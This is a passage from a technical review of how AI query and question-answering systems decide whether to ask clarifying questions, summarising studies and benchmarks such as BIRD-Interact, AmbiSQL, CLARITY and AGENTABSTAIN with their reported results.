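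Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best when it reasoned and then answered without any of the clarification methods. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. The scoring did not penalize length, so the model could do well by covering every reading, much like the third option for the shop.

### Tests with explicit stakes

Dong and colleagues tested the value-of-information rule on four tasks. In two guessing games, an agent asked yes-or-no questions to identify an animal, for a reward of 1, or a patient's illness, for a reward of 10. In the other two tasks, the agent recommended a flight or shopped online from an incomplete request. They compared the rule with several fixed numbers of questions and several confidence thresholds. Without tuning, the rule matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions.

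In a diagnosis game, an agent with a 90% confidence threshold stopped after nine questions to the patient and gave the wrong diagnosis. In an animal-guessing game, it kept asking until question 17, although it had already guessed correctly at question 8. With the value-of-information rule, the agent stopped at question 8 for the animal, but continued to question 13 for the patient and gave the right diagnosis.

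The rule did worse when questions had a higher cost. In tests on the two guessing games with Gemini-2.5-Flash, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points when each question cost 0.05. At a cost of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. The rule still asked questions whose average benefit was less than their cost, presumably because the model overestimated how much it would learn from the replies. Dong and colleagues found that the model's stated probabilities matched reality less well for illnesses than for animals.

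### The cost of running the query

A query on a large database can take minutes and cost money, so a question that narrows it down may save more time and money than it uses. *Data-Aware Socratic Query Refinement in Database Systems* (Zhang, Kosyfaki and Zhou, 2025) presents a system based on this idea, called Data-Aware Socratic Guidance. The system asks at most one question, and only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the dialogue.

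The system measures how unclear a request is from three signals. An LLM rates the vagueness of the wording, a second program checks how many of the terms match something in the database, and the database's EXPLAIN command estimates the cost of the draft query without running it. To choose what to ask about, the system scores each column or other property f that could narrow the request:

S(f) = 0.4 × align(f) + 0.4 × gain(f) − 0.2 × cost(f).

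Here, align measures how well the property fits the user's words, gain is the expected reduction in the number of results, and cost is the extra work of applying the filter. The weights come from trials on a validation set. On a large film database, most queries ran 1.2 to 2 times faster with the question, and a few ran up to 190 times faster. On a set of grocery orders, the speedups were smaller, and some queries became slower.

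In theory, the rule counts better answers and less effort for the user as benefits, but the experiments counted only time and involved no real users. A person needs several seconds to read a question and reply, which would cancel the gain on any query that finishes faster than that.

Running time is also a poor guide to the harm a wrong answer can do. Counting active customers takes the shop's database a fraction of a second, so a rule that asks questions only to save time would accept the model's interpretation without checking with the manager. The method suits a company that pays for every large query, as an addition to a rule that considers errors.

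### Rules with a statistical guarantee

Instead of estimating costs, a company may want a limit on how often the system is wrong. Conformal prediction can provide one. It uses a calibration set, a collection of examples with known answers that the model hasn't trained on. For each example, it records how unlikely the model considered the correct label. With 99 examples and a permitted error rate α of 10%, it takes the 90th-smallest of these scores as a cutoff. For a new case x, it keeps every label whose score is within the cutoff, and the resulting set C(x) contains the correct label y with probability

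P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a worse model produces larger sets. But it requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

RTS, a text-to-SQL system by Chen, Chen and colleagues, uses this method while the model writes its list of tables and columns. Small classifiers use the model's internal activity to predict, at each word fragment, whether the list is about to go wrong. If they predict an error, RTS either stops or asks a person whether the table or column is relevant. Combining several classifiers weakens the guarantee from 1 − α to 1 − 2α, so the guarantee is 80% when α is 10%.

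The guarantee covers only the choice of tables and columns, so a query with the right tables can still use the wrong quarter. It is also an average over all fragments, most of which are correct. If 2% of fragments were errors, classifiers that missed every error would still be right 98% of the time and satisfy the formula. In the tests on BIRD, the classifiers did catch more than the guaranteed share of errors, but the guarantee doesn't imply that result.

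When RTS stopped at every alarm, it chose tables for 68% of BIRD's questions and was right for 98.9% of those. It stopped on the rest, which were the 19% of all questions it would have got wrong and another 13% where stopping was unnecessary. With help on about a third of the questions from someone who always replied correctly, RTS raised a small model's execution accuracy to 64.7%, compared with 55.8% for the best published method using the same model. Chen and colleagues also gave RTS's requests for help to students, and those without SQL experience answered 89% of the hardest ones about columns correctly.

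A system can also carry a guarantee on its final answers, but in one study the guarantee failed when experts judged them. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had models write 50 queries for each question and grouped those that returned the same result. The system answered only if the largest group was big enough. Conformal methods set the cutoff to limit wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions, counting a refusal as harmless. When two SQL experts judged the answers of two models, the actual rates were 20.0% and 17.2%.

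The mathematics was sound, but some wrong queries in the calibration set were labeled correct because the labels came from comparing results on a single database, as execution accuracy does. With a stricter automatic check on many databases, the measured risk rose by 2.7 to 10.2 points, depending on the model and how the researchers split the data. The stricter check also disagreed with the experts, accepting some queries they rejected and rejecting some they accepted.

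Even a correct limit of 10% needs careful reading. If the system answers half of all questions and gets 10% of the total wrong, then one in five of the answers people see is wrong. To limit errors among the answers it gives, a system has to refuse a good deal. Liu and colleagues cite a formula for the minimum share of refusals,

(μ − α) / (1 − α),

where μ is the error rate without refusals. If the shop's system is wrong 30% of the time and the manager will tolerate 10%, it must refuse at least 22% of questions, even if it withholds nothing but wrong answers.

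The assumption of exchangeability is hard to maintain in a company because new employees ask new questions. The guarantee also doesn't extend to databases that were absent from the calibration set. Each stored correction changes how the system answers, so the calibration results describe an earlier version of the system. And a limit on the error rate doesn't account for how much harm each error does, so a wrong figure given to investors counts the same as one that a manager looked up out of curiosity.

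### Where the numbers come from

The main objection is that the calculation looks exact but its inputs are guesses. The probabilities come from the same model that may have misread the question, and people set the costs by hand. In REVOIR's question-answering test, a message has no cost up to a word limit, such as 100 words for the system and 50 for the user, and a higher cost beyond it. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question, although the tenth surely annoys people more than the first. They also score each method using the same costs they gave the rule, so their results show that the rule handles a given set of costs well, but leave open whether any real user has those costs.

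To decide whether to ask, a system only has to estimate p well enough to place it above or below the break-even value. With d = 0.5, the shop's system should ask whenever p is above 0.17, so an estimate of 0.3 can be quite far off without changing the decision. With d = 0.9, the break-even value is 0.36, so a small error can change the decision, but the wrong choice then adds little cost. If p is really 0.4, for example, answering costs 1.12 and asking costs 1.

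Misjudging whether people notice errors does more damage. If the shop believes that d is 0.9 and it is really 0.5, the system answers at a cost of 1.8 when asking would have cost 1. REVOIR's tests don't cover this case. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it with an inattentive user who sometimes replied "Just go with your best guess", and it still performed well. But that user withheld information, which is a different problem from a manager accepting 41,200 without checking it. Only studies with real people can show how common such managers are.

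A company can also measure some of the inputs without relying on the model. Suppose the shop's system gives 1,000 answers without asking, and users correct 150 of them. An analyst checks a random sample of the other 850 and finds that about 18% are wrong, which suggests about 150 unnoticed errors. The shop can then calculate the average cost of answering as 0.15 × 2 + 0.15 × 10 = 1.8 without knowing p or d separately. It still has to assign a cost to an unnoticed error, and it should repeat the calculation for each kind of question. The analyst will have few cases to check for rare kinds with costly errors, where the assigned cost matters most.

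## Labelled test sets: whether models recognise ambiguous questions

A system can decide whether a clarifying question is worth asking only if it has recognised that the manager's words have more than one meaning. To measure how often models recognise ambiguity, researchers label questions as ambiguous, clear or unanswerable, then compare the labels with how a model classifies or handles each question. *To RAG or Not to RAG, That Is the Question* describes Ambrosia+, a large set of this kind with 6,777 questions, of which 2,535 are unanswerable.

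A good score on such a set can reflect one or more of four abilities: noticing that the manager's question is unclear, locating the problem in the word "active", choosing to ask her instead of answering anyway, and answering clear questions without asking for clarification. The last ability matters because a system that asked about every question would catch every ambiguity and still be useless. Few test sets measure all four.

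### Reading the question and comparing queries

The simplest way to look for ambiguity is to ask the model, a method called introspection. Liu and Erdelt (2026), in *Two Surfaces of Ambiguity*, gave the model the question, the schema, descriptions of the columns and some background notes, and told it to "List every ambiguity you can identify." The model then wrote one clarifying question for each ambiguity, without writing any SQL. When they worded the instruction to steer the model towards what the user meant, it found far fewer ambiguities in how to write the SQL.

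The other method, sampling, looks for disagreement among the model's own queries:

1. The model writes ten different SQL interpretations of the question in one call. A high temperature, the setting that controls how much the output varies, keeps them from being near-copies.
2. A program groups queries with a similar structure and notes where the groups differ, for example in their tables or filters.
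3. In a second call, the model turns these differences into clarifying questions.

At the shop, the ten queries might differ on what "active" means and which dates the quarter covers. The second step was unnecessary, because the model found about as many ambiguities when it saw the ten queries unchanged. Writing each query in a separate call also brought no consistent improvement, even though it took 11 calls instead of two.

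Asking the user whenever the model gives its query a low probability is unreliable, because that is the probability of one exact string, and many strings can express the same query. Suppose the model gives "logged in" a probability of 70% and "bought something" 30%. If it can write the first query in seven equally likely ways and the second in only two, each login string has a probability of 10% and each purchase string 15%. The most probable string then expresses the less probable meaning. Even if the model gave "logged in" a probability of 100%, each of the seven strings would have only 14%, which could be mistaken for uncertainty. Much of a string's probability also depends on words such as SELECT and FROM, which appear in queries for either reading. Comparing what several queries do avoids these problems.

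### What each method finds

Liu and Erdelt tested both methods on 300 tasks from BIRD-Interact, a set of database tasks in which a program simulates the user. The tasks contain 1,550 labelled ambiguities, about five per task. A language model matched each clarifying question to the ambiguities it addressed, if any. The table gives recall, the percentage of labelled ambiguities found.

| Model | Introspection | Sampling | Both |
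|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 61.5 | 59.8 | 70.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62.8 | 66.0 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.4 | 52.6 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 56.6 | 47.2 | 61.4 |

Using both methods takes only three calls. It raised recall by at least 6 points over the better single method on the three open-weight models, and by 4.8 points on Gemini.

The combination helps because the methods tend to find different ambiguities. On the open-weight models, introspection found 85% to 92% of the ambiguities in what the user wanted. It was much weaker on choices that arise only when writing the SQL, such as whether a join should drop customers who have no orders. On MiniMax, introspection found 38% of the ambiguous joins and sampling found 86%. In one task, the user asks for a function that calculates how much of a route a vehicle has completed. Introspection led to a question about the format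 of the result, and sampling led to one about how to handle a total distance of zero. The division isn't strict, since introspection was better at detecting an unspecified sort order.

Both methods nearly always missed ambiguities about rounding. The sampled queries rounded differently in 44% of the relevant tasks, but the model usually asked nothing about it, apparently because it treated rounding as cosmetic, as most managers probably would.

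True recall is somewhat higher than the figures in the table. For 265 of the labels, the ambiguity concerns a background note that the researchers hid from the model. A hidden note and the phrase that refers to it often have separate labels, but the scoring program credits each clarifying question with only one label. When Liu and Erdelt allowed more than one label per question, the two methods' recall for the hidden notes rose from 20–30% to 72–86%.

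Sampling led to at least one clarifying question on 98.8% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model. That may be correct here, since the tasks have so many labelled ambiguities, but a model told to write ten different interpretations will produce them even for a clear question, so the method hardly helps a system decide whether to ask. It does suggest what to ask about, but the two methods together produced about ten questions per task after duplicates were removed, which is more than a manager will answer to get one number.

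Liu and Erdelt also gave the questions to an agent that had to complete the tasks. Its reward was 0.7 times the share of tasks it solved plus 0.3 times the share in which it also solved a follow-up. With the questions from both methods, the reward rose by 7.2 points on GLM, 7.3 on MiniMax and 2.8 on Qwen, though the improvement on Qwen could be due to chance. Introspection alone gave similar gains of 7.3, 6.7 and 2.1 points. The additional ambiguities that sampling found were mostly about details of the SQL, which the benchmark treats as non-critical, and the agent could ask only about three questions. A single introspection call may therefore be enough for a company that wants to ask at most one or two questions.

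Sampling helped more when the task was to answer every reading of a question. On 1,149 ambiguous questions from another test set, AMBROSIA, Qwen found all the labelled readings for 2.5% of the questions by itself, 7.2% with introspection, and 13.4% with introspection and sampling together. But with both methods it produced about seven different queries per question, and precision fell from 45% to 21%. A manager who received the results of all these queries would have to discard most of them and might still not find the one she wanted.

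### From noticing to locating

*AmbiSQL* (Ding, Lin and Zeng, 2025) describes a system from Alibaba whose prompt defines seven kinds of ambiguity, with examples. Three concern the database, such as an unclear choice of column. Four concern outside knowledge, such as whether "after the end of the Vietnam War" refers to an exact date or a whole year.

For each ambiguity, AmbiSQL writes a multiple-choice question and may add a snippet of the relevant table. The user picks an option, and the system checks the clarified question for new ambiguities before passing it to a text-to-SQL system. It also stores the user's choices and replaces an old one when she changes her mind. Multiple choice suits a manager who doesn't know the column names. But if her intended meaning is missing from the list, she may pick the nearest option, and the system will treat that as her intent.

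Ding and colleagues tested AmbiSQL on 40 ambiguous questions. The text-to-SQL system answered 37 correctly with AmbiSQL's help and 17 without it. The team chose the questions to cover its own seven kinds of ambiguity and included no clear ones, so the result shows how much the right reply can help when a question is known to be ambiguous.

An outside test of AmbiSQL was less favorable. Sarwar and colleagues ran it with GPT-5 on CLARITY questions in which one or two terms could refer to several columns. They recorded how often the system detected an ambiguity and how often its clarifying question and suggested columns matched the actual problem.

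| Source of the questions | Ambiguous terms | Noticed (%) | Matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | One | 99.6 | 57.8 |
| Spider | Two | 100.0 | 20.4 |
| BIRD | One | 98.9 | 50.1 |
| BIRD | Two | 100.0 | 5.4 |

Adding examples from CLARITY to AmbiSQL's prompt raised the match rates for one term to 62.2% on Spider and 57.7% on BIRD, but made little difference to the rates for two terms.

The near-perfect detection rates mean little, because every question in this test was ambiguous and a program that flagged every question as ambiguous would have scored 100%. The match rates are more informative. If the shop's system asks the manager which quarter she means but overlooks "active", it has detected an ambiguity but will still count the wrong customers. She may trust the number more because the system checked with her.

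But the lowest figure is uncertain. BIRD provided only 45 questions with two ambiguous terms, and judging by the percentages, AmbiSQL matched two of those questions. With the older GPT-4.1, it matched 11. A language model judged the matches, and it may have rejected some sensible questions that listed slightly different columns.

### Examples of ambiguous questions

Showing GPT-5 a few ambiguous questions with all their readings helped it write every valid query for questions with one ambiguous term, and it also helped for questions with two. For questions with two, the share with a complete set of queries rose from 5.2% to 23.4%. It reached 60.1% when the examples also stated which term was ambiguous and which columns it could refer to.

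Part of this gain probably has little to do with ambiguity. Without examples, GPT-5 wrote at least one correct query for only 19.2% of the questions with one ambiguous term, and the older Llama-3.3 did better. The scoring compared the structure of the queries, so the model may also have learned from the examples what form of SQL the test required. But learning the form can hardly explain the jump from 23.4% to 60.1%, because the examples contained the SQL in both cases. Naming the unclear term and its candidates seems to help in its own right.

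Correction stores usually pair each question with a single query, so their examples never indicate that a question can have several readings. If the manager has answered a clarifying question about "active", the system could save both options along with her choice. No experiment described here tested this, but it would take little effort to try.

Sarwar and colleagues also varied how helpful the user's reply was. On Spider, GPT-5 produced the right result in 79.3% of conversations with a detailed reply and 77.2% with a partial one. The difference may be small because the partial replies still contained useful hints, such as "prod name" for a column called "Product Name". When the reply was unhelpful, such as "I don't know", GPT-5 scored 70.0%. In CLARITY's example of such a conversation, the correct response is to write no query. If the same rule applied to all such conversations, GPT-5 guessed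 in up to 30% of them.

### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

A model that can identify an ambiguous question may not ask the user to clarify it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested this with 1,000 factual questions from AmbigQA, a set based on real Google searches. Of these questions, 575 were labelled ambiguous and 425 clear. Su and Cardie first asked ten models to judge whether each question was ambiguous. Separately, they asked the models to answer the questions and counted how often the models replied with a clarifying question. In half of the runs, the prompt also contained Wikipedia passages retrieved for the question. The table gives percentages for five of the models.

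| Model | Ambiguous questions judged correctly | Clear questions judged correctly | Asked about ambiguous questions, without passages | Asked about ambiguous questions, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 48.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 38.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 69.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 38.4 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 31.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

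(The judgements in the table are those made without passages.)

GPT-4.1 recognised three quarters of the ambiguous questions but asked about almost none of them. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers that people rate as helpful, so models learn not to express uncertainty. The instructions may also explain part of the gap, since the models were told to judge the question in one case and to answer it in the other. But a typical query system also tells its model to write a query, so the second case is more realistic.

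The passages made most of the models more accurate and less likely to ask. They also made several models more likely to judge a question clear, whether or not it was. With passages, GPT-4o correctly judged 64.2% of the clear questions, up from 38.1%, but 62.4% of the ambiguous ones, down from 80.3%. Su and Cardie conclude that the models take the passages as a sign that the question can be answered, instead of using them to find other readings.

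Stored corrections may have the same effect, though this is an inference, because Su and Cardie tested neither SQL nor stored examples. If the prompt includes the shop's query from May, which counts logins, the model may assume that logins define "active" and not ask. Unless the company has agreed on that definition, the stored correction then prevents a clarifying question that is still needed. A company could check this by running the same ambiguous questions with and without stored examples and counting how often the system asks for clarification.

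These models are old, but somewhat newer ones behave similarly. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Qwen3, on 1,832 questions from the same source. By default, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 3% of the questions.

### Whether to ask, decline or answer

Baan and colleagues tried to improve this with Belief-Augmented Generation, which shows a model its own uncertainty by sampling ten of its answers to a question and putting them into a new prompt. The model should answer directly if the answers agree, ask for clarification if they address different readings of the question, and decline to answer if they contradict each other on the facts.

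Accuracy rose by 18.5 points on average with the best prompt for each model. However, this figure excludes questions that a model declined, and for the Qwen3 models most of the improvement came from declining. The models were poor at picking out the ambiguous questions. Depending on the model, 55% to 64% of the questions it chose to clarify were ambiguous, compared with 52% to 55% of those it answered directly. Gemini chose better when it did not see its samples, and 77% of the questions it clarified in that setting were ambiguous.

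This is probably because samples can also differ when the model doesn't know the answer. In some cases, the models then invented an ambiguity to explain the difference. For example, when the samples named different actors for the same role, a model might ask which film version the user meant, although there was only one.

The same confusion could affect a query system that relies on sampling. If the model has no information about how the shop marks test accounts, some of its ten queries may exclude type 9, others type 5, and others nothing. The queries would then differ because of missing local knowledge, which a clarifying question to the manager won't supply.

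Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, point out that even an ambiguous question may not need clarification. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but rarely does. They therefore look for questions that the model would get wrong without clarification and right with it. This criterion is close to the value of information, though it treats all errors as equally serious.

The Intent-Sim method has the model write a clarifying question and then simulate ten replies from the user. A program groups replies with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the simulated replies were about awards she won and 20% were about nominations. That gives 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. Because Intent-Sim samples what the user might mean instead of what the answer might be, a gap in the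 model's knowledge should affect it less. In the test accounts example, the manager's simulated replies might not vary even though the queries would.

The improvement was small. Zhang and Choi measured how often a method gives a higher score to a case that clarification would improve than to one it wouldn't. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. Intent-Sim scored between 0.50 and 0.63 across six combinations of task and model. Asking the model directly whether it needed a follow-up question scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The models were GPT-3 and Llama 2, so current ones may do much better, but Baan and colleagues' results for newer models suggest the problem remains hard.

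### False alarms on clear requests

The models in Su and Cardie's experiment rarely asked unnecessary clarifying questions when answering, but most of them readily called questions ambiguous when asked to judge them. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 51.8% of the clear questions. It also flagged about half of the ambiguous questions that annotators had rewritten to be specific. A company that tells its model to check every question for ambiguity may therefore go from getting too few clarifying questions to getting far too many.

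How bad this would be depends on how many of the company's questions are ambiguous. In Su and Cardie's sample, 57.5% are, so about two thirds of the questions GPT-4.1 flagged were ambiguous. Suppose only 200 of the company's next 1,000 questions are ambiguous. With the same error rates, the system would flag 151 of these and 414 of the 800 clear ones, so only 27% of the flagged questions would be ambiguous. Employees who keep getting unnecessary clarifying questions will probably start clicking the first option.

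A test that contains only ambiguous questions can't reveal this. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, avoid the problem by using pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, an AI agent has everything it needs and should act. The other is the same except for a single change, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records, that should make the agent ask or refuse. The agent gets credit for the pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts scores zero, and so does one that always asks. If it acts at random with probability p, its expected score is

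p × (1 − p) ≤ 0.25.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models across 263 pairs, with 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On the kinds of problem most relevant to a query system, the best scores were 69.4% for requests missing a necessary detail and 53.3% for ambiguous requests.

On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks in which they should act, but held back in only 59.1% of those in which they shouldn't. The balance varied a good deal between models. Gemini 3 Flash completed 91.7% of the first group and held back in 43.6% of the second, while the figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 76.5% and 79.0%. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than older ones, but later versions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek completed more tasks and held back less often. A company that switches to a stronger model should therefore retest whether the system asks when it should.

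About half of the pairs only required the agent to look something up and report it, as a query system does. The models held back about as reliably on these as on tasks that changed something, such as sending money. But AGENTABSTAIN counts both a refusal and a clarifying question as correct. If the shop's system refused to count active customers, it would avoid a silent error, but the manager still wouldn't have a number or any hint of how to get one.

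### Where the ambiguities come from

Labelled ambiguities are often artificial. Sarwar and colleagues built CLARITY from clear questions that already had a correct query. A program picked a column from the query and searched the schema for similar ones. GPT-5 then invented a term that could refer to any of these columns and put it into the question. Three other models checked the result. This way, the researchers know which term is ambiguous and what it could mean, and a company can create such questions from its own database without paying annotators.

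Three experts checked 448 of the questions and conversations and confirmed nearly all the labels. The lowest pass rate was 81.2%, for questions from BIRD with an ambiguous stored value. But the experts judged whether each question met the definition of its category, which doesn't establish that anybody would ask it.

One of CLARITY's questions asks for the total lesson time where the "appellation" is Janessa and the "identity component" is Sawayn. A real user would write "for Janessa Sawayn". The strange wording makes the ambiguity easy to notice, which may be another reason the detection rates are so high. It may also make the columns harder to match than an ordinary word like "active" would. The system may not need to ask the user, because it could look up which column contains "Janessa". Sarwar and colleagues left ambiguous values out of some of their tests because the model would have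 needed to see the whole database, but a deployed system can run a small query to check.

AmbigQA's questions come from real users, but their readings are partly artificial, because annotators searched Wikipedia for every possible answer and then wrote a specific version of the question for each. For a question about the female singer on "Gimme Shelter", they distinguished the singer on the recording from the one on tour. Baan and colleagues suspect that most people wouldn't recognise such questions as ambiguous, and note that nobody can now find out what the original users meant. Some of the answers counted as failures to ask for clarification may therefore have been sensible guesses.

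The labels also don't depend on who is asking, so a term may be labelled ambiguous even if the user's department has defined it. An annotator who sees only one suitable column may label a question clear even if two departments use a term in it differently.

A company could build a more realistic test from its own log. Two employees from different departments would independently write down what they think each of a few hundred recent questions means. Where they disagree, the person who asked could say what she meant, if she remembers. The company would also know roughly what share of its questions is ambiguous, and so how many false alarms to expect.

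## Simulated conversations: whether asking leads to correct answers

Once the system recognises that "active" is ambiguous, it still has to ask about the right word, understand the shop manager's reply and turn it into a query that gives her the right number. To test all of this together, researchers let the system talk to a user simulator that knows what the manager means. They score the final query, and often also how much the system asked.

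The simulator makes the test repeatable, since every system faces the same user with the same intent. But a simulator that helps too much invalidates the test. For example, an LLM with the reference query in its prompt may reveal it when the system asks for the correct SQL, and the system can then score well by copying it.

### BIRD-Interact

In *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), each task had to be unsolvable without clarification and solvable with it. Twelve expert annotators took clear tasks and made them unclear by adding vague terms such as "elderly people", omitting details such as the number of decimal places, and removing entries from the documentation that explains a database's special terms. The test set has 900 tasks, 600 in a full set and 300 in a lite set with cleaner databases.

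In an example from Huo and colleagues, a user wants to rank artifacts by how urgently they need care. The system asks how to measure urgency, and the user names the "Artifact Vulnerability Score". The annotators have deleted the definition of this score, so the system has to ask again, and the user supplies the formula. Once the query passes its tests, the user builds on what the system has just created by asking a follow-up question about the most urgent artifact.

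The simulator works in two stages. First, an LLM sorts the system's question into one of three categories:

- The question concerns a labelled ambiguity, for which the annotators have marked the relevant piece of the reference query.
- The question is reasonable but concerns something else, in which case a program looks up the relevant piece.
- The question is improper, for example because it asks for the solution, and the simulator refuses to answer.

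In the second stage, an LLM writes a reply that fits the category. Huo and colleagues tested this design on 2,100 expert-labelled questions. Ordinary simulators mishandled up to 67.4% of the improper questions, while the two-stage design cut the failure rate to 2.7% in the best case.

The test has two modes. In the conversational mode, the system may ask clarifying questions, then submits a query and gets one chance to repair it. The number of questions it may ask is

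m + λ,

where m is the number of labelled ambiguities in the task and λ stands for the user's patience, normally 3. In the agentic mode, the system chooses freely among nine actions, such as reading the documentation, running a query or asking the user. Each action uses up part of a budget of

6 + 2m + 2λ.

For a task with four ambiguities, this allows seven questions in the first mode and a budget of 20 in the second.

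The table gives success rates on the full set, in percent. "Both parts" means the model also solved the follow-up, which it receives only after solving the first part.

| Model | Conversation: first part | Conversation: both parts | Agent: first part | Agent: both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 10.3 |
| o3-mini | 24.0 | 15.8 | 19.8 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3 | 14.2 | 27.8 | 12.7 |
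| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 22.0 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.5 | 8.5 | 17.2 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.0 | 8.3 | 21.0 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 8.7 | 29.2 | 17.0 |

Huo and colleagues ran each model once, so differences of two or three points may be chance. GPT-5 solved the fewest first parts in conversation and the most as an agent, and these results are too far apart to be chance.

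To find out why, Huo and colleagues gave GPT-5 the clarifying exchanges that Qwen3-Coder and o3-mini had conducted and had it write only the query. GPT-5 did much better, so its weakness in this mode came at least partly from the questions it asked rather than from its SQL. In the agentic mode, it could compensate by exploring the database.

The test can't show whether follow-ups are harder than first parts, because a model reaches a follow-up only if it solves the first part, and the tasks it solves are probably the easier ones. Follow-ups look harder in the table, and Huo and colleagues describe them that way, but every model did better on the follow-ups it reached than on the first parts. As an agent, GPT-5 solved 58% of the follow-ups it reached.

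The manager's question is a reporting task, the harder kind. As an agent, GPT-5 solved the first part of 58.4% of the data-management tasks, such as changing records, but only 15.6% of the reporting tasks. Huo and colleagues think reporting depends more on business rules that differ from company to company.

They also varied the user's patience on the lite set, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved steadily as it got more turns. Huo and colleagues propose judging a model by whether, given enough turns, it does as well as it does on the same task without any ambiguity. This standard is useful because it separates poor conversation from poor SQL. Better questions won't help a model that can't write the query even when everything is clear.

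These scores are out of date because newer models have replaced all seven. Models have become much better at writing SQL for clear questions. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes a system that correctly answered 93.0% of a corrected set of BIRD questions without any conversation, matching the people Li and colleagues tested. The customer-service tests described below suggest that some newer models also ask much better questions. But recent work on BIRD-Interact doesn't always use newer models. For example, Wang and colleagues still ran their memory agent on it with GPT-5 in June 2026.

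### What each question adds

*Sphinteract* (Zhao, Deep and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler test, which makes the gain from each further question easier to see. Seven SQL experts first wrote queries for 64 questions from KaggleDBQA, a test set with eight real-world databases. At least three experts answered each question. All their queries and the reference query returned the same result for only five of the 64 questions.

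Their system, Sphinteract, first writes a query and shows it to the user with its result. If the user rejects it, the following cycle begins:

1. The model summarises what earlier replies and rejected queries have made clear.
2. It checks for four kinds of remaining ambiguity: in the question itself, in the choice of column, in the stored values and in the form of the output.
3. It asks a multiple-choice question with three suggested answers and room for a different one.
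4. It writes a new query, and the user accepts or rejects that.

One of the questions was "Where is the first 'BWR' type power plant built and located?" The model asked whether "located" meant the country or the coordinates. After the reply, it asked whether "first" referred to the start of construction or of operation, and then wrote the correct query.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the queries and questions, and GPT-4o simulated the user and was given the reference query. The table gives execution accuracy in percent when the prompt for writing SQL contained no worked examples.

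| Clarifying questions allowed | KaggleDBQA | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.3 | 32.1 |
| 1 | 53.4 | 45.7 |
| 2 | 64.9 | 52.7 |
| 3 | 70.2 | 56.3 |
| 4 | 71.6 | 58.9 |

The first question added 24.0 points on KaggleDBQA and the fourth added 1.4. Zhao and colleagues also divided the total gain by the average number of questions the system asked, which gave 23.2 points per question on KaggleDBQA and 12.6 on BIRD. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gained less per question, with 11.6 points on KaggleDBQA and 4.4 on BIRD.

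A user who rejects wrong queries gives the model several attempts, which could raise accuracy even if the model's questions didn't help. Zhao and colleagues checked this by telling the model only that its query was wrong. After four rounds, accuracy was 36.5% on KaggleDBQA and 36.4% on BIRD, so most of the gain came from the user's replies.

The content of those replies also matters. When the prompt included BIRD's explanatory notes, the gain on BIRD fell from 26.9 points to 17.4. Part of the original gain may therefore have come from local knowledge that the simulated user read off the reference query. The shop's manager couldn't get the meaning of account type 9 from a reference query. Other replies revealed only the reference's format. One question asks for the average weight for each position, but the reference returns only the weights, so a query that also listed the positions counted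 as wrong, even though most managers would prefer it.

Sphinteract never asks about a query that is already correct, because the simulated user accepts it. A manager who doesn't know the right number may also accept a wrong query, and then Sphinteract wouldn't ask about that one either. These gains therefore apply to a system whose user reliably notices errors.

When Zhao and colleagues let the model stop asking questions once it detected no remaining ambiguity, accuracy reached only 59.6% on KaggleDBQA and 53.0% on BIRD. The model often stopped too soon, but the user had fewer questions to answer.

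### When the reply arrives

When a query runs in a second, it hardly matters whether the system asks a clarifying question before or after its first attempt. But an agent that works for half an hour on a quarterly report can waste most of that time if it assumed the wrong quarter. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and measures how the value of a reply changes as the work proceeds.

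One study used 84 tasks with a piece of information missing and supplied it at fixed points, in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned". The agents couldn't ask questions. Each point was a percentage of the number of actions that the same model needed when the instructions were complete. The study included more than 6,000 runs with four models.

The table shows the share of cases where at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to program code. "Goal" means the agent didn't know what to produce, and "input" means it didn't know which data to use.

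| When the information arrived | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete from the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
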